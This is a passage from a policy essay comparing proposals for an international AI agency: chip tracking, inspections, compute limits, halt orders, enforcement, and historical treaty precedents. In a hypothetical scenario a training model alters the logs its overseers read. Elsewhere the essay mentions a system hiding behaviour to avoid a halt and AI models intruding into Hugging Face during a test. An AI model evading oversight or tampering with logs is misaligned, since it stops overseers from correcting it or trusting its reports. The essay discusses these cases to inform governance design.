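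Meeting the first-day target depends on work done before the disaster. Intelligence agencies would already need to be tracking clusters of more than 1,000 chips, and governments would need to have trained staff and prepared buildings for any chips that had to move. A body that started looking for clusters only after an incident would be slower. It would also have to look for smuggled chips, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

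Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because developers may learn to train one model across many small sites. The supply chain makes this practical. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that only one to three companies in the world can carry out many of its steps, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item on the international control list for nuclear equipment. A register could therefore cover almost every new chip soon after it started, but chips sold before then could stay hidden for years.

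### Getting inside

If a government agreed, inspectors could enter its data centres almost at once, count the chips and install cameras. A standing right to enter would require a treaty, and the IAEA needed six years to get wider access rights after the discoveries in Iraq.

It is harder to learn what the chips are doing, especially without exposing the company's secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The other three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The methods that rely on people need relatively little preparation, but Baker and colleagues think cheats could probably get around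 the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

That progress would take years. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers would need less than two years, not counting installation, to design and test one promising device, a secure processor that sits beside an existing chip. Scher and colleagues rely on an earlier estimate of two to five years for monitoring built into the chips themselves. Factories would then have to make the new chips, or technicians retrofit old ones.

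Simpler methods could fill some of the gap. Inspectors could restrict the cables between groups of chips so that a data centre could still run models for users but could not efficiently join a large training run. As a crude fallback, the MIRI draft requires operators to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. Inspectors can confirm that a machine is off without new technology.

Trained people might be scarcer than equipment at first. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of whom are critical to building the most advanced models. An agency could borrow specialists from national testing institutes within weeks, but in a crisis their own governments would want them too. Rival states would also have to trust the specialists to be neutral, and that trust probably takes years to earn.

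### Judging the danger

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit AI systems by what they can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. Their draft therefore limits computation, measured in operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs are unrestricted. A separate limit of 10²³ applies to further training of existing models. These limits are strict, since 50 to 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025.

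Miotti and Wasil (2023) proposed the same upper limit two years earlier in *Taking control*. Below that limit, developers of risky systems would have to produce positive evidence that their systems were safe. Miotti and Wasil admit that experts do not yet know how to produce such evidence. But this rule, like the approach in *The Essential Convergence*, puts the burden of proof on developers, so a regulator who cannot yet judge a system only has to measure its size to stop it.

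But the size of a training run becomes a worse guide to a model's ability each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, after a little over four years a developer could use 10²² operations to match a model that took 10²⁴. The draft requires no approval below 10²² operations, which sixteen H100s can perform in about a week. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training and lets the treaty's technical body propose lower limits.

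Limits on training also do little about systems that already exist. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, it was not obvious that running existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. Anthropic's figures suggest that this has changed, so controls might now have to cover the use of models as well as their training, which Scher and colleagues had warned would be more intrusive.

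### Making an order hold

Governments can already stop companies on their own territory, as the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 model showed. No international body can order a state to stop. A body with that authority could write and send an order in minutes, but states would first have to create the authority by treaty.

Even excellent inspection would not settle what governments should do when a state decides that it will be safer if it breaks the rules. During the bombing of Iran, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who also worked on the study by Baker and colleagues, made this point in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*. He writes that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about the country, yet this had not prevented the fighting. He still likes the idea of a similar agency for AI and thinks that chips are easier to track than nuclear materials.

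He also describes a "last mile" problem. The United States and Israel agreed on most of the facts about Iran's nuclear programme but apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. Inspectors might similarly track the world's ten largest data centres without learning that a company had disabled an important safety feature because it slowed automated research.

Scher and colleagues take a different lesson from Iran. They cite the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025 as a precedent for enforcement. Their draft agreement allows a member state to take "protective actions", including cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes, if there is credible evidence that anyone is working towards superintelligence in breach of the agreement. The state should try sanctions first if there is time, publish its reasons, and stop when the threat has gone. The other members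 promise not to treat a measured action as aggression.

Armies and government hackers already exist, so using them for enforcement needs agreed rules more than new capacity. Peaceful pressure works more slowly. Belfield proposes denying advanced chips to states that lack a certified system of regulation. That would hold a country back over several years as its old chips wore out, but it would not interrupt a training run already under way.

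Brundage notes that the 2015 nuclear deal tried to keep Iran about a year away from a weapon, to give other countries time to respond. He thinks the equivalent time for some important change in AI might be months, but could conceivably be hours or even seconds. By Scher and colleagues' figures, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass their limit of 10²⁴ operations in under three hours. Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them might force a rogue state to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but it would also end the many harmless uses of AI. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips and rely on monitoring.

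The next table shows how quickly governments could build each power. The entries are rough estimates, and those in the middle column assume that the governments concerned cooperate.

| Power | Possible within weeks of an incident | Takes months or years |
|---|---|---|
| Finding clusters and training runs | Locating the largest data centres, if intelligence agencies have prepared | A register of smaller clusters (up to two years) |
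| Entering and inspecting | Visits, chip counts and cameras | A binding right of entry, and secure equipment that shows what chips are doing (roughly two to five years) |
| Judging danger | Measuring computation and running existing tests | Tests that reliably show a system is safe (nobody knows how long) |
| Ordering a halt | Orders from governments to their own companies | An international order that binds states |
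| Making the order hold | Sanctions, sabotage or force by individual states | Agreed rules for using them, and chips that other states can switch off |

### Four designs on the day of an incident

*We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) proposed an international AI agency on 6 July, five days before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Simon Chesterman, who teaches at the National University of Singapore, and Wendy Hall, who teaches at the University of Southampton, both served on the UN's advisory body on AI. The agency would gather evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reports, help governments train regulators, and host a trusted forum for information about the most serious risks.

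Chesterman and Hall argue that the world will already have failed if it waits for a crisis to build serious institutions. They write that the agency they propose would not "license every model", which leaves open whether it might license some, but they do not propose any power to inspect a data centre or halt a project. On the day of an incident, the agency could collect the facts and warn its members, but somebody else would have to stop the crisis. Chesterman and Hall would let willing countries begin without the United States and China, so at first the agency might have no member with authority over the companies most likely to cause the incident.

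Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, describes an agency that gains functions in five phases. National institutes first test new models, then form a network, and governments then agree on safeguards at summits. Next, the agency monitors whether companies comply, and finally it tries out inspections of data centres. Belfield expects national rules to come first. Under those rules, the largest training runs, above about 10²⁶ operations, would eventually need approval from regulators, who could halt any that broke the rules.

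This agency's ability to respond to a disaster would depend on how much of it had been built by then. The testing institutes and their network exist now, so in an incident today it would have evaluators and useful contacts but no inspectors. Belfield says that building all of his institutions "may take years or decades". He presents gradual growth as a strength, but it would be one only if no decisive failure happened before the last phase.

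The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would be both a laboratory and a regulator. Miotti and Wasil would let only MAGIC train systems above 10²⁴ operations, so it could stop the most dangerous legal project itself during an incident. For other projects, it would have people watching for danger, a way to raise the alarm, and a "kill switch" for halting training or withdrawing a model from use. The switch is a set of prepared instructions to developers and to the companies that rent out chips. It would work well on a company in a member country, but for states that stay outside, Miotti and Wasil suggest only diplomacy, sanctions and limits on chip exports.

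MAGIC's proponents wanted most of the major AI powers to sign a treaty within a year of Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. They drafted one, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrows principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. No government has adopted it, so MAGIC could do nothing if an incident happened today.

The MIRI draft would give inspectors the most access and information. They would already be inside every declared data centre, and each country would have submitted a register of its clusters within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. A technical body could order a pause if monitoring showed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors" during training. An incident during a test, like the one that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, might fall outside that clause. The United States and China would govern the system through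 an Executive Council, which could add members later and would act only by consensus. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions.

| Design | Could it enter a data centre that day? | Could it order a halt? | What if a state refused? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency proposed in July 2026 | No | No | It could warn other members |
| Agency built in five phases | Only once inspections had begun | National regulators could, in their own countries | Members could withhold advanced chips |
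| MAGIC | Its own site, and others through member governments | Yes, in member countries | Sanctions and limits on chip exports |
| MIRI draft | Yes if declared. Elsewhere within 24 hours, if the US and China agreed | Yes, unless the US or China vetoed it | Any member could use sanctions, sabotage or force |

### A model that evades its overseers

To see how much the strongest of these designs would add to the weakest, suppose an American company finds that a model it is training has been altering the logs its overseers read. A Chinese company is training a similar model, and nobody outside that company knows whether its model does the same. The American company would like to stop and investigate but fears falling behind.

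Suppose first that both countries have joined Chesterman and Hall's agency and agreed to report serious incidents within three days. (Their article sets no deadline.) The agency learns of the problem on day 3. By day 5 its staff have compared it with earlier cases and told other members what to look for. Other developers could then search their own records, as Anthropic did in July. The American company can pause its run whenever it likes, and its government can probably force it to.

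In China, only the company and the Chinese government can act. On day 10 they reply that they have checked and found nothing. The agency has no right to send anyone to confirm this, and nobody has broken a rule. The American company now has to decide how long to stay paused while its rival carries on. If the two governments began negotiating a right to inspect that day and moved as fast as governments did after Chernobyl, they would have a text in about five months.

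Under the MIRI draft, both runs would be legal only if they stayed below 10²⁴ operations. American and Chinese inspectors would have approved each run in writing, in person, before it started. The technical body might notice the altered logs as soon as the company did, and it could order a pause on day 0. The order can cover a whole class of training runs, so it could stop the American and Chinese runs at once. Neither company would fall behind the other by pausing, and each government would have its own people in the other's data centre to confirm that the machines had stopped.

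But China could veto the order, because the draft lets a country use its veto to protect its own projects. The United States could then raise a formal complaint. China would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself, but the council could not find China in breach without China's agreement. From about day 5, the only option left under the treaty would be protective action, which a member may take on its own judgement and which the council reviews afterwards. The United States would be considering an attack on a training run that its own inspectors had approved.

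A secret Chinese run would be worse. Suppose American intelligence officers, alerted by the first discovery, find signs of an undeclared data centre. The draft lets them ask for a challenge inspection, and inspectors must get in within 24 hours of its approval. But China would have to approve it, and a government with something to hide would be more likely to refuse. Even if China agreed after taking the five days it is allowed to explain, inspectors would arrive on day 6. By then a site with 100,000 H100s could have done about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, fifty times the legal limit and more than twice what Belfield reports for GPT-4.

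The stronger treaty could stop both runs on the first day, which the weaker agency could never do, but only if neither of the two main powers used its veto. After a veto, both designs leave the matter to bargaining between Washington and Beijing. The treaty would still have given them better information and a recognised reason to complain, but it would also have made an attack easier to justify.

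### Dormant authority

Governments could prepare the strongest powers without using them yet. They could register chips, train inspectors and agree on the wording of a halt order that would become binding only when certain conditions were met. Miotti and Wasil suggest a similar fallback, in which governments that cannot limit computation immediately at least build the institutions and equipment to do it later.

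They also want governments to rehearse every few months. Officials would simulate an emergency and time how long it took to halt a training run or to withdraw a product such as ChatGPT for a few minutes. Drills would reveal outdated phone numbers and untested software before a real emergency. Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual route to their treaty in which the United States and China would test ways to check chip use before any limits existed. Their final text also gives the head of the technical body a small emergency power to change the limits on computation at once if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

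The benefit of dormant authority is speed. In the earlier model, if each incident has a 10% chance of being unrecoverable, cutting the delay from six years to a week raises the chance of success from 49% to 90%. But if the agreed condition for activating dormant powers is an incident, they still come too late when the first incident is unrecoverable.

Governments could choose an earlier condition for the halt, such as a jump in the share of AI research that AI does, or the discovery of a model evading oversight. Let q again be the chance that the first incident would be unrecoverable, and let d be the share of those incidents for which the condition would be met beforehand. If the halt always works and takes effect immediately, the chance of avoiding an unrecoverable first incident is 1 − q(1 − d). With q at 0.5, that chance rises from 50% to 90% if d is 80%, but only to 60% if d is 20%.

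d is probably lowest for the systems that matter most. A patient system of the kind Yudkowsky describes would avoid any behaviour it knew would lead to a halt. A halt condition based on training computation does not depend on how the system behaves, but it weakens as training becomes more efficient.

Somebody also has to declare that the condition has been met. If the member states vote on it, a country whose companies are ahead can block the declaration. An automatic condition avoids the vote but will sometimes produce false alarms, so governments may set the threshold too high to be useful. The disagreement over Iran suggests that the condition should be something inspectors can measure, such as the number of chips in use, rather than a judgement about what a company or government intends.

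Inspectors need access to data centres from the start, and companies have to report what their systems are doing, or nobody will know when the condition for activating the dormant powers has been met. Only the power to order a halt and the means of enforcing it can stay dormant until then.

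## Can governments grant such powers without a disaster, and what would they risk by doing so?

Creating even a dormant power to halt AI projects requires a treaty, and the United States and China would have to agree to it without the pressure of a disaster. They would risk giving strong powers to a body that might abuse them, or spending heavily to guard against a danger that was never real.

### Why agreement looks out of reach

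Wilkinson and colleagues expect progress to come from crises partly because they see so many obstacles to it beforehand. In their Chatham House paper, they argue that the United States has no incentive to accept international limits on its AI companies because it can regulate them itself whenever it likes. China cannot accept inspections that would reveal its confidential training methods or model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. Many poorer countries depend on one of these two countries for technology and would rather secure access to AI than restrict it.

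Regulators also have far less money and information than the companies they regulate. In 2023, Britain promised its testing institute £100 million over two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than the major AI laboratories spend in a week. Most tests of advanced models belong to the companies that make the models, so governments struggle to agree on how dangerous the models are. When the UN decides by consensus, it tends to adopt only what its least willing members will accept.

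These are good reasons to expect slow progress, but the claim about American incentives is too strong. American law cannot stop a Chinese company from losing control of an AI system, and Washington's interest in an incident channel with Beijing suggests it knows this. Chinese secrecy is a harder problem, because inspectors who only count chips cannot learn what a model can do.

### The plan to give up the bomb

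Governments have seriously considered a very strong international body at least once. In March 1946, experts including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote the US State Department a plan to put atomic energy under international control. As *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes, the experts thought inspections would not be enough, so they proposed a UN authority that would own the world's uranium and run every atomic activity with a military use. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that none would gain too much if the system broke down. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

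Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the UN that June, made it harsher. His version removed the Security Council veto in atomic matters and promised violators swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack. It would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would keep its bombs until the end of the process. A few days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order, with countries destroying all atomic weapons within three months. His plan kept the veto and let each country set its own penalties for violations. In December ten countries voted for the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

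Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would probably have failed even with better diplomacy. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where to bomb the Soviet Union. Stalin also opposed foreign inspectors, and after Hiroshima he was fully committed to building his own bomb. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years and saw no urgent need to give it up. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and the two countries' arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

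*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the field, finds that researchers usually treat this failure as a warning. But the failure also weakens the case for waiting for a crisis. Baruch presented his plan ten months after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, so governments refused to give up the weapon even after seeing what it could do. If the plan's failure shows that institutions can't obtain strong powers, that may be true even after a disaster.

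A deal on AI might be easier in one respect. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that the superpowers could have found a fair bargain more easily if they had been equally strong, but only one had the bomb. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, an opinion article, says that Chinese AI models have stayed only a few months behind the leading American ones. A deal would be harder in other respects. Private companies develop most advanced AI and already sell it around the world. A country that can retaliate after a nuclear attack gains little from more warheads, but nobody knows of a similar point at which better AI would stop being worth having.

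### Treaties that came before a disaster

Rival powers have sometimes agreed on limits in advance. Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. It bans military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent and lets the main members send observers to any station at any time. This was a much broader right of inspection than the IAEA had at the time, and American observers used it to visit Soviet bases in 1964. But there was little in Antarctica to hide. Nobody could mine there profitably, and scientists from both blocs had just spent eighteen months working there on a joint research programme. The seven countries that claimed territory could keep their claims as long as they stopped pressing them.

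The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon. The superpowers had received a small warning five years earlier, when an American nuclear test in space damaged several satellites. The treaty lets countries visit each other's Moon bases, though none existed at the time, but gives no country the right to inspect satellites. Neither superpower gave up much, since each could already hit the other with missiles launched from the ground. The Soviet Union later deployed a missile that would enter orbit and come down before completing a full circuit, and American officials accepted this as legal.

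The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a closer precedent for AI because biology, like AI, has many peaceful uses. Some harm had already occurred, since Japan had used germ weapons in China during the Second World War. The convention required countries to destroy the biological weapons they already had. President Nixon had renounced the American ones in 1969, partly because nuclear weapons were a better deterrent and cheap biological weapons would mostly help weaker countries. The convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing, and an anthrax leak from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people in 1979. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections.

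None of the three treaties created a body that could order a country to stop anything. The only valuable thing anyone gave up was a biological arsenal, and the United States had a substitute for it. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. A 1987 treaty on shorter-range nuclear missiles fits this pattern. The superpowers destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for years, but they kept other missiles that could reach the same targets. Still, the treaty shows that rivals can accept intrusive inspection without a disaster to prompt them.

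Whether AI has a substitute depends on what governments believe about the next generation of systems. If they expect those systems to be somewhat better at work that current ones already do, they could accept a limit and make do with what they have. If they expect them to give their owner a decisive military advantage, accepting a limit would be like giving up the atomic bomb in 1946. People who warn that superintelligence would be overwhelmingly powerful may therefore make a treaty seem both more necessary and less attractive, unless they also persuade governments that nobody could control it and that it would destroy even its owner.

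An alarming demonstration might persuade some politicians without hurting anyone. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that after an Anthropic mathematician claimed to have proved a famous conjecture with Claude's help, Meta's AI chief warned of losing control over self-improving systems. Members of Congress renewed their demands for curbs on AI, although nobody had confirmed the proof. Congress is still far from passing a law, let alone ratifying a treaty.

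Scher and colleagues try to make their treaty easier to begin by offering a staged version that builds up slowly from the present situation. But the order of stages was one of Moscow's main objections to the Baruch Plan in 1946. A country that has to reveal its secrets first takes most of the risk. Stages would be fairer if both countries opened similar data centres to inspection on the same day.

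### AI as normal technology

Governments might be right to refuse to grant strong powers even if they could agree on them. The most developed argument for this is in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies and that it will change society over decades. They still consider AI important, and put it in the same class as electricity and the internet.

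They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building products with them, and people and organisations slowly learning to use those products. Electricity barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Concern about safety slows adoption further. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

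Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same caution to prevent most disasters. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as fast as possible and it stole them, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it an important job. They call a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims a "speculative" risk, meaning nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and research might settle the question. They consider deception by AI systems an engineering problem, and think better AI will also help people detect it.

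Like Wildavsky, they favour resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and keep working, and they want governments to concentrate on it. For example, a fraudster and an honest user can ask a model for the same persuasive email, so spam filters and safer browsers protect people better than restrictions on the model. Laboratories that make DNA to order can likewise check for dangerous sequences, whoever designed them.

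The opposite policy is nonproliferation, which keeps powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on freely downloadable models. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would create new dangers. If most of the economy ran on a few approved models, a single flaw could affect all of it, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread in the 2000s. Fewer outside researchers could study the models closely. And as training became cheaper, governments would have to watch more people to enforce the same rule. This is a serious problem for the draft by Scher and colleagues, which already covers groups of chips small enough to fit in an office.

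Some measures that protect against one kind of danger make the other worse. Freely available models might help defenders everywhere, but if one could escape human control, nobody could recall it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor discuss why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid progress. They do not use probabilities to choose between the two views, because estimates of AI risk differ enormously and cannot be based on similar past events or precise models.

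Kapoor and Narayanan defended their position again in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They were replying to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) by the American journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed that AI would change the economy slowly but thought its unpredictable new abilities justified extraordinary measures. They count a measure as more extraordinary if it targets harm that has not happened yet, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. A power to halt AI projects worldwide would do at least the first two.

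Kapoor and Narayanan argue that such measures would delay others only briefly, because rivals and freely available models catch up with the leading systems within months. They also note that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and later administrations relaxed these rules, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. But Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for companies to adopt AI, so their evidence about slow adoption has little bearing on misuse or on a system that escapes.

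The events of 2026 fit some parts of their view better than others. Ordinary businesses are still slow to adopt AI, which fits. The columnist in Mint notes that OpenAI has published hundreds of mathematical manuscripts while his own bank still lacks a chatbot that can fix a problem with a transfer. The Hugging Face intrusion is harder to reconcile with their view, because careful adoption by customers could not have prevented an attack that began in an internal test. Hugging Face did stop the attack, as resilience should allow, but that is weak evidence that resilience would stop an attacker that wanted to stay hidden.

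Narayanan has since suggested that governments regulate AI that improves itself in a closed loop, with no people involved. Commenting on Anthropic's figures from September 2026, he doubted that handing more research tasks to AI would lead to an intelligence explosion, because people would still do the work between tasks, which nobody can specify precisely. He welcomed this bottleneck because it keeps people in control. A closed loop could remove that control, and he thinks regulating it is arguably more important and practical than limiting computing power.

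Narayanan and advocates of strong powers therefore agree on more than it may seem. He would regulate a particular kind of AI research before it caused a disaster, and enforcing such a rule would require inspecting the companies. In a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, he called fears about human extinction, among others, "valid things to worry about". His original essay with Kapoor also advised policymakers to be ready to change course if AI developed differently than expected. Governments could not do so quickly without trained inspectors and a right of entry.

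### A regulator that nobody could remove

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot uninvent a technology. Most of the balls so far have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed), but there might be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, if anyone could have made an atomic bomb from simple materials, cities might not have lasted long after the discovery.

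He argued that if the urn contains such a ball and people keep drawing, they will need much stronger policing and global governance than they have now. His example of such policing was a device that everybody would have to wear, whose cameras and microphones would let software and officials watch for forbidden work. He thought the protection was a considerable reason to build such powers, but did not claim that it outweighed every objection. Despots could use the same surveillance to suppress opponents. If a harmful ideology or a narrow interest group captured a world government, that government might never let anyone try a better system.

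A permanent dictatorship of this kind would be an unrecoverable disaster by the definition used here. Officials could also do serious damage without ruling the world. They might license their own country's companies and refuse foreign ones, or let the companies that first wrote the rules use them to keep out competitors. In 1946 the Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn predicted that an international atomic authority would really be American. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect the same of an AI agency whose experts had mostly worked in California.

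Strong powers can also provide a reason for war. Zaidi and Dafoe recount that in 1949 the military analyst George Eliot wanted the United States to threaten atomic attacks on Soviet nuclear facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. He would have used a plan for avoiding an arms race to justify starting a war. The right of "protective action" in Scher and colleagues' draft carries a similar danger, despite its conditions.

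No existing international body comes close to permanent rule, which partly answers the fear that a new one might impose it. States can usually leave, as North Korea did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and the United States has done with the World Health Organization. An agency that had no army and depended on rival governments for its budget would be much more likely to become useless than tyrannical. It also wouldn't need to watch individuals as long as dangerous projects required thousands of chips, though this safeguard would weaken if training required fewer.

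The danger of someone capturing the body depends largely on its powers. A body that can stop projects but builds nothing itself is less dangerous to capture than MAGIC, the proposed regulator with its own laboratory, because whoever captured MAGIC would also control the strongest AI in the world. The planners of 1946 saw a similar problem, so they wanted to spread the atomic authority's plants among several countries.

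Powers that expire would help too, as long as the people who hold them cannot easily extend them. American presidents have repeatedly renewed an emergency over Iran that Jimmy Carter declared in 1979, because renewal takes only a signature. An international halt that lapsed unless both the United States and China agreed to extend it would be much harder to make permanent. But the veto that protected each country from an abusive authority would also make it easier for either country to end the halt while the danger remained.

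Power can also become concentrated without an international authority. If one company or government built a superintelligence first and managed to control it, its leaders might dominate everyone else. So governments have to compare the risk of abuse by a strong international body with the risk of abuse by whoever would win the race.

### When a mistake is permanent

Some people would settle the argument by being cautious whenever a mistake cannot be undone. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained when this makes sense, using the example of a government deciding whether to develop wild land without knowing how much people would later value the wilderness. The government can build later if it waits, but it cannot restore the land after building. They showed that waiting therefore has extra value, even for a government that does not mind taking risks, because it can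 use what it learns in the meantime.

An invented example shows how this might apply to AI. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of causing an unrecoverable disaster, with a loss of 100 units, and otherwise brings benefits worth 20. Going ahead now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8. Suppose a delay would reduce the benefits to 15 but reveal whether the project was safe. The government could then cancel a dangerous project, so waiting would be worth 0.9 × 15 = 13.5. If the delay revealed nothing and the project then went ahead, waiting would be worth only 0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 100 = 3.5. In this example, waiting is better only if the government learns whether the project is safe and can act on what it learns.

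In this example the delay does no lasting harm. Now suppose that only a strong international body can impose the delay, and that its powers might lead to a permanent dictatorship, which would also be a loss of 100. The last column of the table shows how large the chance of dictatorship can be before going ahead without the delay becomes the better choice.

| Chance that the AI project is disastrous | Value of going ahead now | Value of waiting if nobody abuses the powers | Highest acceptable chance of permanent abuse |
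|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.8 | 14.9 | None, since going ahead is already better |
| 5% | 14.0 | 14.3 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 8.0 | 13.5 | 4.8% |
| 20% | −4.0 | 12.0 | 14% |

Someone who thinks the project has a 20% chance of causing disaster should accept a fairly large risk of tyranny to delay it, while someone who thinks the chance is 5% should accept almost none, even if they fully agree that permanent mistakes deserve special caution. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody can justify any of these probabilities, and they are probably right that nobody can say which estimate is correct. But a government that refuses to estimate them still has to choose, because creating no powers also carries a risk.

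A long halt might be a permanent mistake in another way. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* replies to Miotti's call for a ban by listing threats that advanced AI might help people survive, including asteroids, engineered viruses and runaway climate change. If a virus killed most of humanity because a ban had kept AI from designing a vaccine, nobody could correct the error afterwards. This argument is stronger against a century-long ban than against a pause of a few years. It is also weaker against limits on the largest new systems, since existing models and specialised tools could still help design vaccines.

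Arrow and Fisher's reasoning can also support waiting to regulate. According to a review in Jotwell, which publishes short reviews of legal scholarship, Narayanan and Kapoor mean that anything governments do now to prepare for superintelligence will be mistargeted. If so, governments would do better to learn more before creating a powerful body that is hard to reform. But they can create powers later only if no unrecoverable disaster happens first, and preparation can itself produce the missing information. A register of chips or a duty to report incidents would help governments learn and would be fairly easy to abolish.

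The case for acting early is therefore much stronger for some powers than for others. Governments could close a register, send inspectors home or cancel a temporary halt, but they might find it impossible to take back control from an institution with a monopoly on superintelligence. Inspections can leak secrets and guide a military attack, but a country can usually refuse the next visit.

### Is a modest body better than nothing?

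Many people would say this debate has little practical importance, because governments might create a modest body but will not create the strong one. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, also preferred a modest body for other reasons. They argued that inspectors can detect tiny traces of nuclear material but would struggle to contain software, and that moving too fast to control AI could do harm. They proposed an agency inspired by the UN's climate panel, which would collect evidence and support negotiations. Their objection to nuclear-style inspection is weaker for a register of chips, because chips are physical objects that only a few factories can make.

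The history of atomic energy somewhat supports the case for a modest body. *You need to know about the Baruch plan*, a forum post, points out that the original plan failed and that the much weaker IAEA came eleven years after Baruch presented it. Afina and Lewis credit the agency with helping to stop several countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Insisting on full international control would have prevented this valuable achievement.

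But the agency did not solve the problem the Baruch Plan was supposed to solve. The United States and the Soviet Union could accept it partly because it did not restrict their own nuclear weapons, and they went on to build thousands more. A modest AI body could similarly help most countries test products and report accidents while having no authority over the most advanced projects in the United States and China. It would be better than nothing, but those projects might pose the largest danger.

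A modest agency could also do harm if governments used it as an excuse to stop negotiating. There is little sign that this happened with the IAEA, since talks on the Baruch Plan had collapsed years before it was founded. The risk seems greater for AI, because ministers could announce a new agency and claim to have dealt with a problem few voters understand. Founders could reduce that risk by requiring the agency to report publicly what it could not inspect, so that nobody mistook its silence about a project for approval.

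Governments also have options between a forum for discussion and a power to halt AI everywhere. Narayanan and Kapoor support incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, early warning systems and more openness from developers, which they think would be useful however AI turns out. Advocates of a halt need the information these measures would provide to know when to call for one. The two sides could therefore agree on the measures without accepting each other's view of superintelligence.

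That list doesn't include the right to enter another country's data centres, which is one of the powers that take longest to obtain. The Antarctic Treaty suggests that countries grant such rights more readily while they have little to hide. American and Chinese data centres already contain valuable secrets, and if AI keeps improving, each government will have more to lose by letting the other in.
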